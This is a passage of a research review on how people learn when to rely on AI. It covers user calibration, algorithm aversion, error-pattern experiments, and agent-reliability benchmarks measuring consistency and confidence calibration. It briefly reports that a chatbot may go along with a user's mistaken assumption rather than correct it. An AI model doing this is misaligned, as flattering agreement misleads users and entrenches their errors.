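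The study left out models that use external tools or extended reasoning, both now standard. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from four later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples do not show how common such failures were. In Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, the best 2026 models got nearly every attempt right. Such failures are therefore probably much rarer than in 2023, though they still occur.

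### Confidence lost in the wording

A model's answer could help users by showing how sure the model is. When a model chooses among possible answers, it assigns each a probability, which serves as an internal measure of confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) compared this measure with users' confidence in the same answers.

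Steyvers and colleagues found two gaps. Steyvers's university describes the "calibration gap" as a mismatch between what models know and what people think they know, with users generally overestimating how accurate the answers are (UC Irvine, 2025). The "discrimination gap" concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made users more likely to overestimate accuracy. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence.

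Users may therefore find AI failures hard to predict partly because of how models present their answers. If a model is 55 percent sure of one answer and 95 percent sure of another but states both as plain facts, the wording doesn't show the user which one to check. But better wording can only convey information the model has. In *SciPredict*, the models' own confidence ratings failed to separate their right predictions from their wrong ones, while the experts' difficulty ratings were much better at doing so.

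Explanations can also help people find errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. Explanations written by a language model worked best. People who saw them agreed with 89.2 percent of the AI's correct answers but recovered from fewer than half (47.5 percent) of its wrong ones. Explanations may have been more useful here than in the consultants' chats with GPT-4 because an LSAT question contains the facts needed to test an argument.

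### Strange mistakes and a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested their theory outside mathematics with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked. Its advice is sound, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one asked.

The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. Half of the participants saw mistakes that a person might plausibly make, and the rest saw stranger mistakes that other parents had rated as equally useless. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, a plausible mistake is advice on where to install the seat, and a stranger one is advice on baby food brands.

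Participants who saw the strange mistakes lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80 percent more than those who saw the understandable ones. When offered a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles, 39 percent of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of them (about six people) used Dewey, compared with 3.3 percent of the other group (about 15).

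This is some of the clearest evidence that the kind of error can discourage people from using AI even when the number of errors stays the same. Dreyfuss and Raux consider the reaction excessive because most of Dewey's answers are useful. But the parents had seen only five exchanges and did not know how Dewey worked, so they had some reason to take a bizarre answer as a bad sign. The experiment did not test whether they could predict which questions Dewey would misunderstand.

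### Learning from experience

With practice, people can learn roughly how accurate an AI system is. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when participants learned the correct answer each time, they adjusted their reliance on a model's advice to its accuracy within a few rounds. Outside the laboratory, such feedback often comes late, as with financial or dietary advice, or never.

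People find it harder to learn how accuracy differs between tasks. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants chose either a person or an AI to answer each of 60 mathematics questions, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. A coloured border marked half the questions as grade-school level and half as high-school level. People answered 78 percent of the grade-school questions correctly but only 23 percent of the high-school ones. The AI was right 66 percent of the time at both levels, so the best policy was to use it only for the high-school questions.

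When the AI had a name and a human-like style, 55 percent of participants settled on the best policy at the end, and 34 percent chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", 73 percent found the best policy and 15 percent chose the AI for everything. Someone who thinks of ability as a single scale can easily make the mistake of choosing the AI for everything, because an AI that beats people on hard questions seems bound to beat them on easy ones too.

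The benefit of the plainer presentation is uncertain because this sample had only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309 people who did not know the school level of the questions, the plainer presentation also reduced blanket use of the AI but did not lead more people to the best policy. Participants learned about the AI only when they chose it over the person, which slowed their learning, as in Gans's abstention trap.

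*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy on one task carry over to the next. The 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

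Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. Suppose a user expects an AI to be 80 percent accurate, and is as confident of this as if it had already got eight of ten attempts right. It then gets only four of the next ten right. Together that makes 12 out of 20, so the user's estimate should fall to 60 percent. A user who revised it half as far would lower it only to 70 percent.

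It makes some sense to judge an AI on a new task by how it did on earlier ones, since a generally better system tends to do better on new tasks too, although Biswas and colleagues think rational users would start afresh each time. The harm comes from expecting performance on different tasks to be too closely linked. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Familiarity with AI may make people less likely to assume that it struggles with the same tasks humans do. Exploratory results in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) suggest that difficulty mattered mainly to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

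Real tools can be slower to learn than these simulations. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of people using AI for data science, describes users who needed more than five repeated failures to realise they had misunderstood the system. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) warns that a chatbot may go along with a user's mistaken assumption instead of correcting it. This may reinforce the misunderstanding.

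### Teaching people where AI fails

Researchers have also tried teaching people about a model's weaknesses directly. They sort its past results into groups, find those with unusually high error rates, and tell users to avoid similar tasks. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt did not make people more accurate when they used the model. For the models and datasets it examined, the study found some groups that were large enough to matter and had clearly raised error rates. This suggests that there were patterns worth teaching, so the earlier failure does not show that such teaching is impossible.

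Any such lesson must be general enough to remember and cover a good share of the errors. A warning about images would meet both conditions for the models Kelly and colleagues tested, but no short rule would tell a user which of several near-identical questions a model will fail. Lessons about one tool also go out of date as models change, so *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* recommends teaching people how to revise their expectations when they switch systems.

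## Experiments that separate the error rate from the error pattern

Researchers have to control both how often a system fails and where it fails to find out which matters more to users. They can do this by planting errors so that two groups see the same number of failures in different places, or different numbers of failures in similar places. Such experiments date back at least to research on cockpit automation in the early 1990s. An April 2026 experiment applies the method to generative AI and the jagged frontier.

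### Bidding to use a diagram tool

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed and earned $0.10 for each correct guess. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one, three or five failures, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

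Participants then bid to use the tool on a series of new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and wrote a prompt. The bid determined whether participants paid but not how much, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought using the tool was worth. For someone who expected a 60 percent chance of success, that was $0.30. Participants did not see the results of their own prompts until the end, so they could learn about the tool only from the ten demonstrations.

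| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Worth of a chance at $0.50 if the tool keeps failing at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More failures lowered bids by only 6 cents, although they lowered the value of the chance by 20 cents. After watching nine successes out of ten, people bid as if they expected to succeed about 54 percent of the time. This looks like under-reliance on the best version of the tool. Some participants may also have disliked the gamble or doubted their own ability to write a good prompt.

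Bids averaged $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected easy-task failures to put people off, because a tool that fails at simple things seems harder to predict. They conclude that people "are not averse to jaggedness in this experimental setting".

The data don't rule out an aversion to failures on easy tasks. Each step of two extra failures lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, and the standard error of the easy-hard comparison was about 1 cent. The true effect of failing on easy tasks could therefore be as large as that of two extra failures without producing a significant result. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect differences of about 5 cents, and neither step in the error rate had an effect that big. The experiment shows that the error rate matters, but it can't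 show that the error rate matters more than where the errors occur.

There is weak evidence that it matters whether failures fall on easy or hard tasks. Before and after the experiment, participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, and easy-task failures hurt these ratings more than hard-task failures did (p = 0.036, one-sided). People who saw three easy-task failures also bid about 2 cents less than people who saw five hard-task failures. But people who saw one easy-task failure bid about 2 cents more than people who saw three hard-task failures, as they would if only the error rate mattered.

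The clearest effect was among people who follow AI least. After seeing five failures on easy tasks, they bid 9 cents less than people who follow AI closely and saw the same failures. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, although they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Average bids can also fail to show what people learned. Someone who notices that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid little to use it on those and more to use it on complex ones. Someone who notices the opposite pattern should do the reverse, but both could have the same average bid. The main comparison therefore measures how much people wanted the tool overall, but doesn't show whether they wanted it for the right tasks.

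Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two properties of a frontier. Alignment is how well the frontier matches what the user expected beforehand, and clarity is how certain the user is about where it lies. A tool that fails only on simple diagrams is poorly aligned with most people's expectations, but it can still be clear, because the rule is easy to state after a few examples.

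Both error patterns in the experiment were easy to notice, and the researchers showed the diagrams in order of difficulty to help people see the patterns. Every participant saw the equivalent of system A, the invoice system described at the start that fails only on foreign invoices. The study therefore tests whether people avoid a tool with surprising failures, but provides little evidence about failures that nobody can foresee. Anthis and colleagues expect a lack of clarity to reduce reliance more than a lack of alignment does, but they have not yet tested this.

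### Failures that follow a rule

An older experiment, in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), did vary clarity. In an online game, an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, a worker either accepted Marvin's verdict or pressed a button that gave the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned money on average only when Marvin had more than an 80 percent chance of being right.

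The researchers chose the rule for what counted as defective at random, so nobody could judge the objects unaided. Workers could earn much only by learning when Marvin failed. The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game and removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying, which left about 19 per version.

Even a simple rule took time to learn. In one game, Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. One worker first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The worker learned to overrule it on those too, but then made a mistake on another small red one, and chose correctly every time only after about 45 rounds. On average, workers earned less when the failures followed a two-part rule, such as red squares and small circles, than a one-part rule. They also generally earned less when each object had more visible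 features to consider.

Bansal and colleagues then varied how consistently Marvin failed. In three versions, Marvin failed on 100, 85 or 70 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others. The share of workers making the best choice rose over time towards 100 percent in all three, although less consistent failures made it harder for them to trust Marvin and learn the rule. In a fourth version, Marvin failed on 85 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15 percent of those that did not. Here the share making the best choice hardly improved and stayed close to half.

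The best policy was the same in all four versions: accept Marvin's verdict on objects outside the rule and overrule it on the rest. But in the fourth version, accepting a verdict outside the rule earned an average of only

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent,

compared with 4 cents in the others. The scattered errors made the rule harder to learn and also left less to gain from learning it. With so little at stake, a worker who simply overruled Marvin every time was being cautious at almost no cost, so some of the apparent failure to learn may have been a sensible lack of interest.

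Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether unpredictability stops people from knowing when to delegate, and its results support that idea. Bansal and colleagues conclude that two systems with the same accuracy can lead to different results if one's failures are easier to learn. They advise developers to consider accepting slightly lower accuracy for a simpler pattern of failure.

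The evidence on inconsistency is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because changing how consistently Marvin fails can also change how often it fails. If a quarter of the objects fit the rule in every version, Marvin errs on 25 percent of all objects in the strictest version, 17.5 percent in the 70 percent version and 32.5 percent in the fourth. Workers may have struggled in the fourth version partly because Marvin was wrong more often.

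### When an update breaks what users have learned

Users benefit from learning a model's error pattern only while that pattern lasts. In a companion study from the same year, Bansal and colleagues measured an update's compatibility with the previous version as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They found that updating to a more accurate but less compatible model can make people and AI perform worse together.

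Suppose, for example, that the payoffs are those of the Marvin game and the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right. A user who has learned exactly which 80 and accepts only those earns 320 cents. The new version gets 90 right, but only 72 of them are among those 80. If the user keeps accepting the same 80 cases, the 72 correct verdicts earn 288 cents and the eight wrong ones cost 128. That leaves 160 cents, half of what the user earned before, even though the new version makes half as many errors.

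Updates can also make a system worse. In one test in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), researchers lowered the quality of an AI's advice partway through a task in which people chose between moves. People's choices immediately got much worse and recovered only partly over the later rounds. The change both increased the AI's errors and made people's past experience with it misleading, so the drop cannot be attributed to either one alone.

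### Steady reliability and inattention

Unpredictable performance can protect users. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three simultaneous tasks in a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. The software missed some, and participants knew they had to catch those themselves.

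Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions at unpredictable times. For some participants, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5 percent) or nine (56.25 percent). For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. The alternating schedule averaged about 72 percent, the same as the average of the two steady ones. The average error rate therefore can't explain any difference between steady and alternating software.

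At first, the groups caught about equally many of the failures the software missed. From the second block on, people with alternating software caught significantly more, and after the fourth block they caught over 80 percent. People with steady software kept missing many. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but never caught up. Within the steady group, it made no significant difference whether the software caught 87.5 or 56.25 percent, but with 24 people spread over four schedules, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

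Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People who use a device that always behaves the same way may form an opinion of it early and stop checking whether that opinion is right. When the software's performance kept changing, people kept watching it, and the extra attention did not measurably worsen their performance on the joystick or fuel tasks.

Whether software's reliability is steady seems to affect how well people catch its failures only when they have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When watching the gauges was their only job, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability was steady. Someone who supervises an AI agent while doing other work, as the Alibaba supervisors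 did, is more like the people doing three jobs at once.

These experiments varied whether the software's overall failure rate stayed the same from one block to the next, which is a different kind of unpredictability from the one in the Marvin game. Neither group could tell which malfunction the software would miss next. A firm could therefore reduce inattention by making an agent's error rate fluctuate, but this would not help its staff choose which tasks to hand over. Participants also could not refuse the software, so the experiments could detect over-reliance but could not show whether fluctuating reliability would have led people to refuse it.

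Seeing an aid fail can also make people more watchful. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave participants an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated system, and varied how long participants used it before it failed. A failure changed trust and complacency more than correct recommendations did.

### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

The best-known research on how people react to machine errors concerns a simpler choice, whether to use an algorithm at all. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

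Each participant first saw the results of the model's forecasts, a person's forecasts, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model or a person would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. In most of the studies, that person was the participant themselves.

In all four studies that compared these groups, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of people who had seen it beat the human forecaster, although in one of the airline studies their result could have been due to chance. Seeing a person's mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose that person. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen neither forecaster and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly change people's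 confidence in themselves.

Some of that loss of confidence was justified. The researchers had described the model as sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts", but its forecasts of students' class rankings missed by 22 or 23 percentile points on average. It came within five points, close enough to earn a bonus, about 18 percent of the time. But people were wrong to prefer human forecasters, who came that close only about 14 percent of the time. In the airline studies, people made the same mistake even though the model's errors were about half as large as their own.

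Algorithm aversion is a form of under-reliance, but these studies provide little evidence about unpredictability. The researchers never varied how easily participants could foresee the model's errors. Participants also had to commit to one method before seeing the cases, so even someone who knew which students the model would misjudge could not have used that knowledge. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that the algorithm aversion paper is often cited as evidence about how much people use algorithms in general, when it concerns what happens after they see one err. They found that people preferred algorithmic judgement to human judgement.

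The size of the errors matters too. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants learned how far off an AI or a human forecaster had been. Their aversion to the AI disappeared as its reported error shrank or the human's grew. This suggests that people are averse to the AI partly because of how wrong it is, and not only because a machine made the mistake.

People may even prefer a forecaster with uneven errors. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, based on nine studies with 4,820 participants, found that each unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Suppose the annoyance a forecast causes is the square root of its error. A model that is always off by 16 points then causes an annoyance of 4. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 36 points the other half causes an average annoyance of 3, despite a larger average error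 of 18. Anyone who feels this way will choose the person for the chance of a perfect forecast. Gans assumes an extra penalty for large errors, which has the opposite effect, and a lawyer or a surgeon may have good reason to feel closer to what he assumes.

People also accept errors more easily when they can correct the output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A worker might therefore refuse to let an AI system act on its own but accept the same system as an assistant whose drafts they can edit. That difference would depend more on the worker's control over the output than on how well they could foresee its errors.

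### Why the results differ

Older research on automated target detection found the effect of easy-task errors that Anthis and colleagues had looked for. In two experiments, participants searched for targets with an imperfect aid. When the aid missed targets that people could easily see, they trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult targets as well. They also performed worse overall than people whose aid erred only on difficult targets. The aid's failures on easy targets were no reason to ignore it on difficult ones, so people generalized too far from a pattern they could have used to their advantage.

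Differences in the tasks could explain why the diagram study found no such effect. In target detection, people see the target the aid missed, and they can search for targets themselves. In the diagram study, they watched someone else's prompt fail, and refusing the tool meant giving up the chance of a reward. People have also become more used to AI with strange weaknesses, which fits the finding that failures on easy tasks mattered most to people who follow AI least.

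Other disagreements arise because the experiments changed different things and gave people different decisions to make.

| Study | Did the failure rate vary? | Did it vary how easily users could foresee failures? | What users decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues | Yes | No, both patterns were easy to see | How much to bid on each task |
| Bansal and colleagues | Not as a separate factor | Yes | Whether to accept each verdict |
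| Parasuraman and colleagues (1992) | Yes | No, only how steady the failure rate was | How closely to watch |
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | No | No | Which method to use for their bonus |

People who must accept or reject a system as a whole, as in the forecasting studies, become less willing to use it after seeing it make errors. When the system runs anyway and people have other work to do, as in the flight simulation, steady performance leads them to miss its errors. Neither result shows whether people can tell the cases a system handles well from those it handles badly. Only the Marvin game both paid people for telling them apart and varied how hard that was.

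Overall trust is a poor substitute for that ability. In another test in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, people without expertise answered questions about art with an AI that was right on 19 questions and misleading on five. On the misleading ones, accuracy fell from a baseline of 51.2 to 34.0 percent. People who did better on those five tended to do worse on the other 19 (a correlation of −0.42), which suggests that many of them resisted the AI's advice in general, reducing over-reliance but increasing under-reliance. In a similar test on professional dermatology questions, the misleading advice lowered accuracy less, from 51.0 to 43.9 percent, and the trade-off was weaker.

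### The missing experiment

No experiment described here independently varies the error rate and how easy failures are to foresee while people use AI agents for the kind of work they normally do. *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 conference paper, notes that few earlier studies had compared error patterns at all.

Such an experiment could give accountants an agent that processes invoices. The researchers would plant errors in either 5 or 20 percent of the agent's results. The errors would all occur on foreign invoices for some accountants, on invoices with a visible but easily overlooked sign for others, and at random for the rest. Two error rates and three patterns make six groups. Anthis and colleagues propose a similar extension of their diagram study, in which errors would either be tied to inconspicuous features, such as unusual characters in the labels, or occur at random.

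The accountant would delegate each invoice unchecked, delegate it and check the result, or do it by hand. The researchers could then separately count the correct results people gave up and the errors they let through.

The researchers should also tell some accountants what the error pattern is, as Anthis and colleagues suggest for their own follow-up. If these accountants let through as many errors as the others, unpredictability is probably not the cause. More likely causes would be inattention, as in the flight simulation, or a wish to save effort, as in the model by Huang and colleagues.

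The researchers would need to compare their results with the losses of a perfect decision-maker, which depend on the cost of checking. With the stakes of the worked decision, where a check costs 4, raising the error rate from 5 to 20 percent costs the perfect decision-maker 1.5 per task if the failures are foreseeable. Making the failures impossible to foresee costs 4 at either error rate. If a check costs only 1, unforeseeable failures cost 1, less than the 1.5 from the higher error rate. An experiment with a single checking cost could therefore support either answer to the central question, depending on the cost chosen. The researchers would have to vary that cost and measure how much more real accountants lose than the perfect decision-maker does.

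Time is the main practical obstacle. An accountant who gives 100 invoices to the more reliable agent will see about five errors, which may be too few to distinguish a subtle sign of error from coincidence. The Marvin game could show workers an object every few seconds and reveal the answer immediately, but an invoice takes longer to process, and a mistake in it may go unnoticed until a supplier complains.

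## Benchmark tests of whether agents fail predictably

People can learn which tasks an agent fails only if it tends to fail the same ones. Researchers can check this by running the agent several times on each task. They can also have the agent or a separate program estimate the chance of success, then compare the estimate with the result.

Suppose two agents each succeed on 90 percent of their attempts at a set of ten tasks. One always solves the same nine and never solves the tenth. The other fails one attempt in ten at every task. As with the invoice systems, a user can learn from experience to avoid the first agent's failures but not the second's.

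Outcome consistency puts a number on this difference. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The first agent therefore scores 1 and the second scores 0.8² = 0.64. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

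Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), this measure can be used in the earlier equation that split a user's uncertainty, P(1 − P), into unevenness and run-to-run inconsistency. The inconsistency part is a quarter of (1 − outcome consistency), which is 0.09 for the second agent. An agent's accuracy and outcome consistency are enough to calculate both parts.

If both agents report 90 percent confidence after every task, they are perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence report than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Identical reports score 0.5, no better than random guessing, and reports that are always higher for successes than for failures score 1.

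### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), is the fullest test of these properties. The team evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The team divided reliability into four dimensions: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and safety (limits on the harm a failure does). They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill.

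The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions with short factual answers that an agent must find by browsing the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

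According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times in its original wording. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, made some of the agents' tools fail, and altered details such as date formats. After each attempt, they asked the agent to review its work and rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

The figures below come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models, its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and its pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Calibration here is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, so 0.88 means the agent's confidence was off by 12 points on average.

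| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
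| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The team's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the paper, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The overall score behind that claim averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Most agents already handle broken tools and altered formats well enough to score close to 1 on robustness, so a third of the overall score has little room to rise. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the average to someone delegating work to an agent.

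### Same task, different result

Of the two newest models in the table, GPT-5.5 was less accurate on GAIA than Gemini 3.5 Flash and far less consistent. Its accuracy was 62.8 percent, so a user who knows only that average faces an uncertainty, measured as variance, of 0.628 × 0.372 = 0.234. Its outcome consistency of 0.60 means that 0.10 of this variance, or 43 percent, came from the model succeeding on some attempts at a question and failing on others. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share was about 24 percent.

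The published airline scores seem to rest on three runs of each of the 26 tasks instead of five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5 percent matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, but no whole number of successes in 130. If so, its outcome consistency of 0.829 means that it had mixed results on five tasks, and it must have solved 18 or 19 every time and failed the other two or three every time. A firm that repeatedly gave this agent the same kinds of request could learn to keep back the few it always fails, but results on the five mixed tasks would remain unpredictable.

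Using only three or five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each task will often succeed five times in a row, so its measured outcome consistency over five runs would average 0.71 instead of the true 0.64. The inconsistency shares given above are therefore probably too low.

An earlier version of the study erred in the opposite direction. Its formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, even one with four successes and one failure. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the team's summary of that version, put outcome consistency between 30 and 75 percent. In the corrected results for GAIA, which also include newer models, the range is 58 to 84 percent.

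Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model can attempt a task in more ways, so its runs differ more. That is plausible, but weak models also get some of their consistency from failing reliably. On GAIA, the least accurate agent got only 12.9 percent right, yet its outcome consistency was 0.84, as high as any other model's. τ-bench allows a fairer comparison, because GPT-5.5 failed exactly as often as an old small model succeeded. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the small model an accuracy of 20.5 percent and an outcome consistency of 0.76. GPT-5.5 was somewhat more consistent, at 0.83.

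Agents also varied in how they worked. They tended to use the same kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and on GAIA their costs varied widely. This matters more to someone who has to audit the work than to someone who only wants the answer, because a supervisor who has approved an agent's steps in one run can't assume that it will repeat them in the next.

Consistent failure is sometimes a larger problem than inconsistency. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a report by Toloka, which sells AI training data and evaluations, found that GPT-5.5 solved 52 percent of routine business tasks in all five runs. Its score was only about 60 percent under the most generous scoring method, so most of the tasks it missed were probably ones it seldom or never solved. Such failures are at least repeatable, so a firm could discover them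 by testing, provided that its next task resembles one it has tested.

### Small changes in wording

Real users rarely phrase a request the same way twice, so the Princeton team had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments while keeping all the information. A formal question about the population of a country's capital might become a hurried note ending in "pls". The robustness score is accuracy on the rewritten tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

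On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69, as its accuracy fell from 46.7 percent to about 32 percent when only the wording changed. The newer models lost less, but Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 0.88, and GPT-5.5, at 0.91, still lost roughly a tenth of their successes. GPT-5.5 lost nothing on τ-bench. The researchers think this is because an airline agent has few valid actions, whereas a web search that starts from a slightly different reading of the question can follow a completely different path.

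These ratios may understate the effect of rewording. If a rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its ratio is still a perfect 1, but a user who had learned which tasks it could solve would now be wrong about 20 tasks. The same agents usually recovered when a tool timed out or returned an error, so a firm that tests an agent by disconnecting its database could conclude that the agent is reliable and later see it fail because of how a customer phrased a request.

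### Better calibration, mixed discrimination

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained for it. Part of the improvement, though, comes from higher accuracy. An agent that always reports 100 percent confidence is overconfident by exactly its failure rate, so its calibration score equals its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash had accuracies of 79.2 and 80.8 percent on the two benchmarks and calibration scores of 0.79 and 0.81, the same scores it would have received by always reporting 100 percent confidence.

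Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, calibration on τ-bench rose by 16 points while accuracy rose by 19, so this gain too could have come from making fewer mistakes without getting better at predicting them. GPT-5.5's result on GAIA is more impressive because its calibration of 0.88 is far above its accuracy of 62.8 percent. The best-calibrated agent on that benchmark reached 0.97 with an accuracy of 68.5 percent. The researchers single out Anthropic's models for good calibration, especially Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

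The evidence on discrimination is less encouraging. The paper reports a general improvement on τ-bench but none on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.57, but with 78 attempts each, chance could explain the gap, and Google's newer models did no better than its older ones. The researchers also tested whether accuracy rises when a user discards the results an agent is least sure of. For most models on τ-bench, this worked no better than discarding results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly.

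A drop in discrimination, such as Gemini Flash's from 0.77 to 0.57 on GAIA, does not always leave users worse off. For example, an old model might fail 50 of 100 tasks. In 30 of them it visibly breaks down and reports low confidence, and in the other 20 it gives a plausible wrong answer and is as confident as when it succeeds. Its discrimination is 0.8. If a new model fixes the 30 breakdowns but not the other 20 errors, its discrimination falls to 0.5. A user who discards low-confidence results would accept 20 wrong answers from either model but get 30 more right ones from the new model. Whether this happened with Gemini is unknown, but it would fit the earlier finding by Zhou and colleagues that plausible errors had replaced obvious ones as models improved.

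The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Someone who ignored the agent's reports and always predicted its average success rate, P, would score P(1 − P), which is the uncertainty without the reports. The reports are useful without correction only if their score is lower than that.

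| Model | Benchmark | Squared gap using only the average | Squared gap using the agent's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 0.163 | 0.156 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 0.16 | 0.18 |

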